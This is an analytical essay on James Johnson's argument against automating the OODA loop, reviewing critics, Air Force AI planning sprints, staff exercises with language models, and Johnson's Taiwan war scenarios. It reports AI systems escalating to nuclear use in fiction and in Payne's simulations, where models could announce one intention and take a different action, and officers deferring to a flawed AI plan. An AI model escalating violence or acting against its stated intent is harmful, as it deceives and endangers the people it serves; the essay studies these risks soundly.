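# James Johnson on automating the OODA loop and human command decisions

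## Boyd's decision loop and Johnson's argument for human command

The OODA loop is a model of decision-making in conflict, with four steps (observe, orient, decide and act) that a pilot or a headquarters repeats until the fight ends. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in the Korean War, was using the term by the mid-1970s, and it has since spread to military doctrine and business writing. Many officers and technologists now use Boyd's model to explain the military value of artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that software will take a commander through the loop faster than the enemy can complete it.

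James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues against automating the loop. Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, was then a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen. *Defence Studies* published the article online on 22 July 2022 and in its 2023 volume.

Johnson writes about command and control, which is a commander's authority over assigned forces and the means of directing them. He defends mission command, in which senior officers set the purpose of an operation and their subordinates decide how to achieve it. Its opposite is the task order, which prescribes the steps. Mission command depends on trust and a shared outlook, since a lieutenant who has lost radio contact must still be able to work out what the general would want. Johnson points out that it can also speed up decisions without machines, because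 units that understand the purpose need less supervision.

### The simple loop and the full one

According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an essay on Slightly East of New, a website devoted to Boyd's thought, Boyd spoke of "operating inside the OODA loop" for years without writing down what the loop was, and in 1989 he still described a linear sequence. In that sequence, a person observes to gather information, orients to make sense of it, decides on a response, acts, and then observes the result. In a dogfight, a pilot who completes the cycle sooner acts on a picture of the fight that is still accurate, while the opponent is responding to a move that is already over.

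The full version of the loop appears in Boyd's last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates the sketch there to 28 June 1995. Chet Richards turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), he recalls that he and Boyd argued mostly about which arrows inside the orientation box should be solid or dashed, and which way they should point.

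The two versions differ most in orientation. In the diagram that accompanies Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation has five elements: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that bring them together. Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", so each move is an experiment whose outcome feeds back into observation and reshapes orientation. Orientation also shapes every other step. Besides leading to decision, it has two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control", one back to observation and one directly to action. The first means that people's existing beliefs steer what they look at, and the second means that a practised crew can respond without any deliberate decision.

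On this reading, a fast loop can lose to a slower one. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical contest between two sides, A and B. B's loops are inherently faster, but only A can follow how the other side understands the situation. A therefore controls the pace and shape of events, though B might recover the initiative if A failed to press the advantage. Johnson builds on this fuller reading of Boyd, and he thinks that people who cite the loop to justify faster machines have mostly adopted the simple one.

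### Who wants a faster loop

The armed forces that Johnson criticises aim to compress the loop, and his thesis is about what happens if they succeed. His main American example is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors, units and headquarters of all the US services. In its *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), the Department of Defense proposed using AI and machine learning to "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle" and to act inside an adversary's cycle. The summary divides command into three functions, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and puts decision-making under "act". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the purpose as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", as reported by C4ISRNET (2022).

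Johnson finds a similar ambition in a March 2022 article by Yan Ke, Yang Kuo and Shi Hongbo in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army. They expected AI to automate the loop in the command of autonomous weapons, as part of a wider shift in which machines would replace human observation, prediction, judgment and action. They also stressed training and the human-machine interface.

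Johnson criticises both the Americans and the Chinese authors for leaving out the strategic consequences. This is true of the Pentagon's published summary, which is eight pages long and contains no discussion of escalation. But the summary condenses a fuller strategy that the defence secretary had approved almost a year earlier, and Johnson could not judge what the longer text covers. The summary is also more consistent with his concerns than he acknowledges, since its drafters wanted subordinate commanders trained in mission command and able to act when communications fail.

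### The steps of the argument

Johnson begins by describing war as a non-linear system, in which a small cause can have a very large effect and two actions together may produce something different from the sum of their separate effects. War is non-linear partly because the opponent responds. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, wrote that in war the will "is directed at an animate object that reacts". An enemy who notices a pattern will try to break it or to change the rules under which it held.

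This is a problem for machine learning, which Johnson says predicts from past data. He confines the article to "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and accepts that it improves the speed and accuracy of standardised work such as satellite navigation, logistics and sorting open-source intelligence. Its predictions get worse where data are scarce or an enemy has tampered with them. Nuclear war is his extreme case, because there is no record of nuclear exchanges to learn from. Developers would have to rely on simulations, which contain only the reactions their designers thought to include. Johnson adds that people can reason through a novel situation in a way that machines cannot.

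Prediction fills in missing information, but even with an excellent forecast, people must still judge what matters and what to do about it. They must decide which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, and when a state should sue for peace or de-escalate. Engineers can give an algorithm a goal to optimise, but Johnson does not believe they can write into it everything people care about in war, including mercy and compassion.

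Johnson mentions recruitment, wargames and training as ways to keep prediction with software and judgment with officers, but he expects this division to break down in use. People under stress defer to machines, and organisations politicise intelligence and resist change. Governments that fear a rival will move first want answers sooner, and allies disagree about how much risk to accept. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a system that selects what decision-makers see, without disclosing what it left out, has power over their "cognitive intake". An officer who picks one of four options on a screen still exercises judgment, but only about the options shown.

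Johnson himself calls this a slippery slope argument. The pressures he names are plausible, and he can cite psychological research for some of them. But, as is usual with such arguments, he doesn't estimate how far a staff would slide or say whether strict procedures could stop the slide partway.

Johnson thinks that limiting AI to the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, would do little to keep it from affecting strategy, where leaders decide what the war is for, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that world politics is so interconnected that even a low-intensity dispute can have large consequences. If an AI system helps a crew choose the wrong ship to fire on, the other government's response can give that tactical error strategic consequences.

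### Three conclusions, and what "more important" means

Johnson concludes from these premises that speeding up warfare and compressing decisions will have strategic effects that neither people nor machines can easily anticipate or contain. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on tightly coupled systems, whose parts affect one another so quickly that operators have little time to stop a failure from spreading. Second, he concludes that the handoff from human to machine will become increasingly blurred. Third, he concludes that the spread of AI through military decision-making makes human agency more important throughout the chain of command.

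When Johnson says "more important," he means that armed forces will need human judgment more, not that officers will gain influence. He also expects them to have less of it, because the same tools weaken it. Junior officers who seldom make hard decisions get little practice, and senior officers with a live view of the battlefield are tempted to take over those decisions. Near the end of the article, he warns that AI brought in to support people could leave human "genius" without a place in mission command just when commanders need it most. "Genius" is Clausewitz's word for the quality of mind that lets a commander find a way through confusion, and Johnson links it to Boyd's concept of orientation.

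The double claim makes the thesis harder to test than it first appears, because it fits both a headquarters of attentive, sceptical officers and one whose officers approve whatever the software proposes. Evidence against Johnson would be a force that handed real decisions to software in confused conditions, got good results, and saw no unforeseen strategic effects.

He offers no such test himself. The article is deductive, and he describes its purpose as developing a hypothesis to guide later study of the evidence. In the abstract, Johnson denies that AI can effectively or reliably complement humans in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. But later he grants that it could reduce the burden of processing data and find unexpected patterns for intelligence staff, which would help them understand that environment. His reasoning supports only the narrower claim that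 AI cannot supply the judgment strategy requires. He wrote before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and his argument does not consider general-purpose language models.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay: cheap prediction, dear judgment

The distinction between prediction and judgment comes from the economics of AI. Johnson cites Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), who had used it to reach a similar conclusion shortly before him. In *Prediction and Judgment*, they argued that greater military reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important. Their reasoning is simpler than his. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and demand for butter rises, because the two are complements. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so its complements, good data and clear judgment, become more valuable, and both tend to be scarce in war.

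How short depends on the task. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay, sorted military work by the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work as a team (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

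The essay also argues that who holds authority depends on whether commanders can specify in advance what should happen in each circumstance. If they can, a single judgment at the top can govern thousands of cases, and control becomes more centralised. If they cannot, whoever receives a prediction must make a fresh judgment each time, and decisions move down the ranks. The Pentagon included both tendencies in its 2022 plan, supporting mission command while also calling for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", which are judgments made in advance.

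Johnson agrees with the two scholars less than their shared conclusion suggests. They treat AI and human judgment as complements, so that each raises the value of the other. Johnson doubts that AI reliably complements people at all, and expects it to erode the skill it makes scarce. The scholars' economic argument also works only while machines can supply prediction but not judgment, and they accept that machines can supply both for some well-defined tasks.

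They also put orientation in a different place. In a note to the 2022 article, which the website OODA Loop reprints, they match "orient" with prediction and "decide" with judgment. On that scheme, AI is already automating orientation, and people are valuable for the next step, deciding. Johnson considers orientation the human core of the whole process. The disagreement is partly about terms. Boyd included analysis and synthesis in orientation, and Johnson describes machine prediction as analysing and synthesising data, which would mean that machines already do part of orientation. (Elsewhere he equates prediction with observation.) The disagreement is also substantive, because Boyd's orientation includes culture and experience, which influence what a staff takes a pattern to mean. Johnson does not think an army can hand pattern-finding to machines and keep the rest of orientation intact.

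Johnson also differs from Goldfarb and Lindsay on speed. In their 2020 essay, they questioned the common claim that replacing soldiers with AI will accelerate combat and raise the risk of escalation. They expected a clever opponent to change the problem that the AI had learned to solve, and to attack data, alliances and public support, so that wars would drag on without clear results. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay added that commercial AI has flourished where data are available, opportunities for training are many and companies submit to the rule of law, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and anarchic. Johnson agrees that enemies will adapt but still fears that AI will accelerate combat. Both views could be right, since a long and indecisive war may still include minutes in which a fast system does great damage.

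### Is the loop any use here?

Some critics object to Boyd's loop itself, the starting point of Johnson's argument, and Johnson reports their objections in some detail. They say the loop is too simple and abstract, and that it overrates speed. Johnson cites James Hasik and Jim Storr for the complaint that it offers little beyond air-to-air combat, for instance in managing a nuclear confrontation, a civil war or an insurgency. Others call it unoriginal, or pseudoscience that invokes thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. The loop is also hard to falsify, because almost any decision can be described as observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

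Johnson replies that Boyd never meant the loop as a tested model. He treats it as an analogy, like the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", that helps people think about how commanders and organisations adapt to the unforeseen. This is a reasonable defence of Boyd, but an analogy can organise an argument without proving any part of it. Johnson's conclusions about AI therefore have to rest on his claims about war, machine learning and how staffs behave under pressure, which a reader could accept even while thinking little of Boyd.

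A year earlier, Owen Daniels had raised more pointed doubts in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), asking whether the loop was a sensible frame for military AI at all. Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, argued that talk of "outpacing" an adversary's loop may imply that the enemy thinks as we do and has access to the same information. A focus on speed can also distract from the quality and timing of a decision, and acting at the best moment may be worth more than acting early. The loop also may not scale from a single pilot to a joint force, which has many loops running at different paces and depending on one another, with more points at which something can go wrong.

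Johnson does not discuss Daniels, and his reply to the older critics only partly answers these doubts. The two agree on timing. On scale, Johnson treats the complexity that Daniels describes as a reason to prefer Boyd's full diagram, in which organisations learn and adapt. He also quotes Boyd's remark that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. The problem of the mirror-image enemy is harder to answer with an analogy, and Johnson addresses it separately by insisting that training data reflect the doctrine and strategic culture of adversaries as well as allies. Daniels would rather use AI outside the loop, starting with maintenance, logistics and other support work where representative data exist.

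Orientation is the part of Johnson's article that Michael Raska, in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), took up. Raska, who studies military innovation at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, wrote the note for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government had launched. He cites Johnson for the warning that automating the loop risks marginalising its most vital function. (He also credits Boyd with a line about orientation as the space where "meaning is generated", and his footnote leads to Johnson's article, which does not contain it.)

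Raska says the damage might occur when several AI systems of uneven reliability each reinterpret the same event. Officers can then lose track of what happened, a condition he calls the "digital fog of war". An enemy can make this worse by feeding the systems false data. An unnamed defence specialist told Raska about a less obvious problem, which is that armed forces point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already believe they need to know. Boyd's loop shows this influence as an arrow from orientation back to observation, and more processing power does not correct the problem.

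Johnson denies that machines can orient in Boyd's sense, but Raska expects them to take on that role. He foresees orientation becoming "computational" over the next two decades, done by self-learning systems inside surveillance and command networks, though he concedes that the idea is still largely theoretical. He therefore recommends teaching officers to question algorithmic outputs, ensuring they can override them, assigning clear human responsibility at every step of the loop, and adopting international rules that cover both autonomous weapons and the command systems people use to understand what is going on.

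## The US Air Force's tests of AI battle planning

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments directly relevant to Johnson's strongest claim, that AI cannot reliably complement commanders. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and a military coding team built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of unaided crews. The sprints are part of the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's contribution to the joint command plan that Johnson criticised.

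### The three sprints

DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with an early step in planning. Crews had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as an enemy unit to attack or a friendly force that needed supplies. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), US and Canadian air battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced a similar one with prototypes that the developers had written during the sprint. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors at about the human rate. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since every crew had been through one scenario before using the software.

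The second sprint, that summer, covered a task called "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as crews working without it. In one hour, two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. The software's accuracy was on par with human performance. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to an algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%.

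Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, was more reserved in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Claude said the software took about eight seconds where operators took 16 minutes, and offered ten courses of action (candidate plans) to the operators' three. But some of the plans were not fully viable. In Claude's example, the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account, but still wanted a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future. (Ten plans to three is a far smaller advantage than 30 to one, and neither account explains the difference.)

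DASH 3 took place in September 2025, and the Air Force published its results in January 2026. This time the software had to generate whole courses of action. For example, a bomber might approach a target from several directions, each requiring its own refuelling, intelligence and suppression of air defences. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

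### What the 97% measures

The 97% is the score of the best competing tool, whereas the 48% is for human performance overall. Henley gives no average for the software and no score for the best human crew, so the gap between a typical tool and a typical crew could be much smaller. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account identifies the judges, gives their criteria or says whether they knew which plans came from software.

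Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but they had to solve problems such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapons data, but the operators often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company whose tool scored 97% had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative sections beforehand, which a staff might not have time to do in a real crisis.

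The simulation could not fully include weather either, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. These limits make DASH 3 weak evidence about the kind of error Claude had described, though Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

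Even with these limits, the sprints count against part of Johnson's article. Johnson called the usefulness of machine learning problematic even for routine orders in fast-moving combat, but here software helped with harder work, at least in simulation. A tool can help an inexperienced crew without being better than the best one. But the software started with a briefing that included the operation's purpose and data that people had already verified. It did not have to work out what the enemy wanted or whether its information was false, which are the parts of orientation that concern Johnson most.

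### Who reads 6,000 options?

Generating options faster also creates more work for whoever checks them. Suppose an officer spends ten seconds on each of 6,000 options, which is not long to notice that a weapon won't work through cloud. The review would still take nearly 17 hours, for output that the software produced in one hour. Spread evenly over 20 problems, that is 50 minutes for each problem's 300 options, about three times as long as Claude said crews needed to write their own plans.

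A sensible staff would not read every option, because the software would rank them and show the best few. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund described this arrangement as having a human *on* the loop, where the computer makes and prioritises recommendations and leaves the person some final decisions. A human *in* the loop helps to construct the decision. Ranking could reduce the review to a minute or two, but someone must first decide how to weigh risk to a crew against an hour's delay. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), a paper on planning software for ground combat, lists how best to group options for a decision-maker as an unanswered question.

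A larger experiment in May 2026 suggests that checking need not use up all the time saved. The Air Force joined the three DASH tasks into one sequence, and Henley reported in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that operators served as "expert evaluators" who looked for faults in the software's decision logic. One captain said the team took 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking without the tool, and completed five or six in that time with it. This is one officer's estimate, and developers sat behind the operators, where they could fix problems quickly. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was still under way.

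### Induction, abduction and the limits of pattern-finding

Johnson also has an objection about the kind of reasoning war requires, which better engineering would not remove. Deduction applies a general rule to a particular case. Induction uses observed cases to infer a general rule or predict the next case. For example, an analyst who has watched forty convoys move at night expects the next one to do the same. Johnson explains induction as "inference from general rules", which is closer to deduction. The error has little effect on his argument, because he describes machine learning as finding patterns in past data, which is induction in the usual sense.

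Abduction is inference to the best explanation. The American scientist Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the idea in the nineteenth century, according to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*. Suppose the next convoy moves at noon with its headlights on. The analyst has to think of possible reasons, such as a decoy or an unannounced ceasefire, and choose the one that best fits everything else. Johnson is referring to this ability when he says that people can handle novel situations and machines cannot.

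Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, made this the centre of their case. They argued that war demands abductive decisions, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither kind of logic can replace the other. They concluded that more data or computing power cannot fix AI's limited usefulness in tactical or strategic command. In a note, they called undecidability the biggest hurdle they identified. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. But human commanders have no such procedure either, and a planning tool only has to improve on the staff it assists.

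More recent work partly supports the two scholars' account of how the machines operate. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, argue that mainstream language models generate text from learned associations and only appear to reason abductively. For a headquarters, though, the practical issue is whether the explanations are good. If a model can suggest the decoy and the ceasefire by association, a staff can use the suggestions. The argument from logic therefore needs evidence that association fails to produce explanations that people can find.

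### Language models on an Army staff

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) offer evidence of this kind in *AI Command and Staff*, drawn from exercises with Army officers in July 2025 that were part of the US Army War College's work on AI in wargames. In one exercise, on 1 July, student strategists used Donovan, a Scale AI system, to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's output never mentioned it either. Wilcox and Metcalf call this a failure of abduction.

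The students left out Taiwan too, so the example doesn't show a difference between machines and people. The facilitator who noticed the gap had seen earlier classes and remarked that proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan once it faded from the news. This supports the value of experience, which Boyd included in orientation, but it doesn't show that a language model could never have made the connection.

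The other exercise, on 18 July, shows more about how AI affects a staff. A team in a Pacific wargame asked Donovan, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to realise this, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the delay nearly made the team lose the game. Besides automation bias, they blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever proposal comes first.

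Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, had praised the same feature of AI planning, telling Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A draft that is mostly right saves time if the crew finds the faulty part, but the War College team took half an hour to find it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the software, and that training expose them to its failures. They describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026.

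### Systems that are no longer narrow

In 2026, newer AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer could check step by step. They could not have copied these solutions from past examples. Whatever one calls the reasoning involved, such results undermine the idea that machine learning cannot get beyond its training data.

They are weaker evidence about war. In mathematics, a system can try many ideas, and a checker will easily reject the bad ones. Some military planning is similar, since software can test whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a missile enough range. The DASH tools did well at this kind of planning. But no program can verify why an enemy fleet has turned back. The evidence may be a deception, and the enemy may change course after seeing the response. Human commanders have no checker either, so this does not prove that they judge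 better. But without one, an armed force may discover only during a war that its software has misread the enemy.

The Air Force is now moving towards problems of that kind. After a later sprint in 2026, Ohlund said future experiments would present ambiguous situations with "no perfect answer" (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). The percentage of viable plans will be a less useful measure in those experiments, because competent judges may disagree about which plans are viable.

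Johnson avoids part of this difficulty because his article covers only narrow AI, such as facial recognition and digital assistants like Siri. A model that can write proofs, software and staff papers is not narrow in that sense. Johnson also granted that artificial general intelligence, which would match the full range of human abilities, could complete the entire OODA loop without people and outwit any human adversary. His claim that AI makes human judgment more important therefore applies to narrow systems, which armed forces are starting to move beyond.

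Hunter and Bowen cannot use the same defence. They treat machine learning and narrow AI as the same thing, and they say in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction. Today's leading models learn from data but aren't tied to one task, so Johnson's definition excludes them while Hunter and Bowen's argument still covers them. The mathematical results therefore weaken Hunter and Bowen's argument more than Johnson's.

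### The case for letting AI shape strategy

Some military writers want AI to do much more than Johnson would allow. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that advanced systems should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, because they can find patterns that people miss and can discover new strategies by playing against themselves. Hill teaches at the Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at its cyber command. They compare a future commander to General William Sherman, who in 1863 thought Ulysses Grant's plan to take Vicksburg was reckless but followed it, and it succeeded.

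Hill and Blair accept that the most original plans will be the hardest to understand, and that an AI system's explanation of its own plan may be plausible but false. They would therefore have several independently developed systems analyse the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if the systems agreed. Where they disagreed, people would investigate. Hill and Blair base this approach on field artillery, where soldiers calculate firing data independently and correct their aim after seeing where the first shells land.

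Officers would also have less to review, since they would see only the plans that passed. But gunners can watch a shell land and fire again, whereas a government that has misjudged a rival may not get a second attempt. Agreement also proves little if the systems learned from similar material and share its gaps. In the cyber-attack exercise, Donovan and the students both left out Taiwan.

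## Speed and escalation in a Taiwan crisis

Johnson claims that faster decisions have strategic effects nobody can contain. This claim matters most in a crisis between nuclear powers, where there is little evidence to test it. He has explored such crises in two fictional stories about a war over Taiwan. He has told both more than once, and both end with the use of nuclear weapons.

### The invasion of 2027

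In a 2023 essay for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Johnson told a fictional story in which President Xi Jinping invades Taiwan in 2027. Chinese fighters and drones destroy the island's air defences. Underwater drones then alert the airborne drones that a US carrier group is a threat. The airborne drones are low on power and out of contact with their controllers, so they decide on their own to attack. The carrier's crew try to destroy the swarm first, but the drones disable the ship.

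The Pentagon responds with a limited conventional raid on Yulin, the naval base on Hainan Island that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing sees this as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. It strikes US forces in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii, hoping to force the Americans to back down.

| Step | Who decides | What AI contributes |
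|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | Xi | Drones for the assault |
| Drones attack the carrier group | The drones | The decision itself |
| US forces raid Yulin | The Pentagon | Choice of weapons and timing, from a list of approved targets |
| China strikes Japan and Guam | Chinese leaders | Nothing that Johnson describes |
| China sets off a nuclear explosion off Hawaii | Chinese leaders | Nothing that Johnson describes |

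Only the attack on the carrier depends on AI, and a submarine captain who had lost contact with headquarters might have made the same choice. The war turns nuclear because the Americans pick Yulin without understanding how Beijing will see it. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, and it can happen without AI. One side worsens a conflict by deliberately doing something that crosses a line it did not know the other side had drawn.

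Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, changes the invasion scenario. The AI system on a US ship mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China's systems recommend retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand the situation. AI now drives most of the escalation, and Johnson does not explain why the US makes the first mistake instead of China.

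### The flash war

The older story, from Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), is set in 2025. The United States rushes out an AI advisory system for logistics and other non-lethal work before testing is complete. China, afraid of losing its advantage, fields a similar one.

In Johnson's scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 06:30. Disinformation, cyber intrusions and movements of Chinese nuclear missile launchers follow. At 07:20 the US system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House approves a bomber flight through the strait. China's system then detects heavier message traffic between the US Pacific command and the Pentagon, and raises its estimate of the threat. At 07:45 it recommends a pre-emptive strike on US forces, including those on Guam, and Chinese military leaders approve it at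 07:50. At 07:55 the US system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and millions of people die in the exchange.

Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and people authorise every attack. But they decide within about five minutes of receiving advice, and that advice already concerns matters far removed from logistics.

In Johnson's 2025 version, the war takes place in 2030 and lasts 48 hours instead of 85 minutes. Taiwan's coastal missile batteries now deploy automatically. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so the United States presumably joins the war, though Johnson's summary does not mention it. The longer timescale weakens the point about speed, because leaders who have two days can telephone each other and ask their staffs to check a warning by other means.

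### From haste to a misread signal

Both stories rely on the same mechanism. Each government fears that its rival will decide faster, so it gives software more of the work and deploys it sooner. Its staff then have less time to check the output. When the software misreads a signal, the reply goes out before diplomats can explain what the signal meant. That reply really is hostile, so a warning from the other side's system would be justified.

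In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) describes how time pressure harms diplomacy. A leader in a crisis often has to show resolve while also making clear that the armed forces will hold their fire for now. Rivals need time to interpret such a mixed message, and Johnson expects it to be lost when time is short. In *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, he writes that AI accelerates an existing trend towards speed, precision and complexity, which reduces human control.

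Johnson reasonably defends fiction as a way to find routes to war that ordinary analysis might miss. But a story cannot show how likely a route is, because the author decides that each step follows from the last. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one has. The whole sequence would occur about 3% of the time, however convincing the details. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak, calling his arguments about nuclear brinkmanship "mostly deductive" because so little is known about how nuclear escalation works.

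### Does AI buy time to think?

AI could also give leaders more time to think in a crisis by finishing the staff work sooner. The best planning tools in the Air Force's sprints finished it in a minute. Whether leaders gain time overall depends on what the opponent does.

In a hypothetical crisis, a government has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and its staff need six of them to assemble the facts and options. AI cuts the staff work to one minute. But the opponent can adopt AI too, and its faster operations might shrink the time available from ten minutes to four.

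| | Opponent does not speed up (ten minutes) | Opponent speeds up (four minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** (six minutes of staff work) | Four minutes to deliberate | Staff work unfinished |
| **With AI** (one minute of staff work) | Nine minutes to deliberate | Three minutes to deliberate |

A government that adopts AI alone gains five minutes. If both sides adopt it, each has one minute less than if neither had adopted it. Yet each side is better off with AI whatever the other does, so the fear of being slower is rational, and a side that held back alone would only leave itself unprepared.

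The result depends on the assumption that the opponent's speed-up leaves four minutes. If it left six, a government with AI would have five minutes to deliberate, more than it started with. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other situations. Faster staff work does not shorten a missile's flight, so AI is more likely to reduce the time available earlier in a crisis, when each side is deciding whether to move its forces first.

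In 2022 James Johnson wrote that AI could give commanders more time to make informed decisions, which might be stabilising. A year later he still accepted that it appears to give them more time to deliberate, but argued that it also speeds up war and compresses decision-making. He has no measurements to show which effect is larger.

One wargame suggests that AI advice can even delay a decision. In a Taiwan crisis game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, leaders took longer because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, cites the game as a warning, arguing that commanders need to decide quickly. This is in tension with his earlier case against haste, because the careful checking he wanted from officers in 2022 takes time.

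### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel at the console, judged the alarm false and told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert carried the system's highest confidence level. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile.

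The Soviet warning system only reported incoming missiles, but Johnson, in his 2022 article, treats it as having ordered a launch. Petrov stopped a false warning from reaching the people who could have ordered a nuclear strike, so he did not veto a strike. Nazir and Imtiaz think retaliation would otherwise have been almost certain, but nobody can know this, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide.

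The correction makes the case more relevant to AI, since armed forces are much more willing to use software for warning and analysis than for launching weapons. Petrov could doubt the alert because he knew how the satellites worked and that they could fail. An officer who receives a 94% probability from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct has less basis for judging it. The case supports Johnson's view of the value of experience, though one good decision is little evidence of how often officers under such pressure decide correctly.

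### Language models in command

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, simulated nuclear crises with no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

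On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war. Payne also included accidents, which sometimes turned a nuclear-level action into a more extreme one. Only the side that suffered the accident was told that it was unintended.

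At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating lesser nuclear actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

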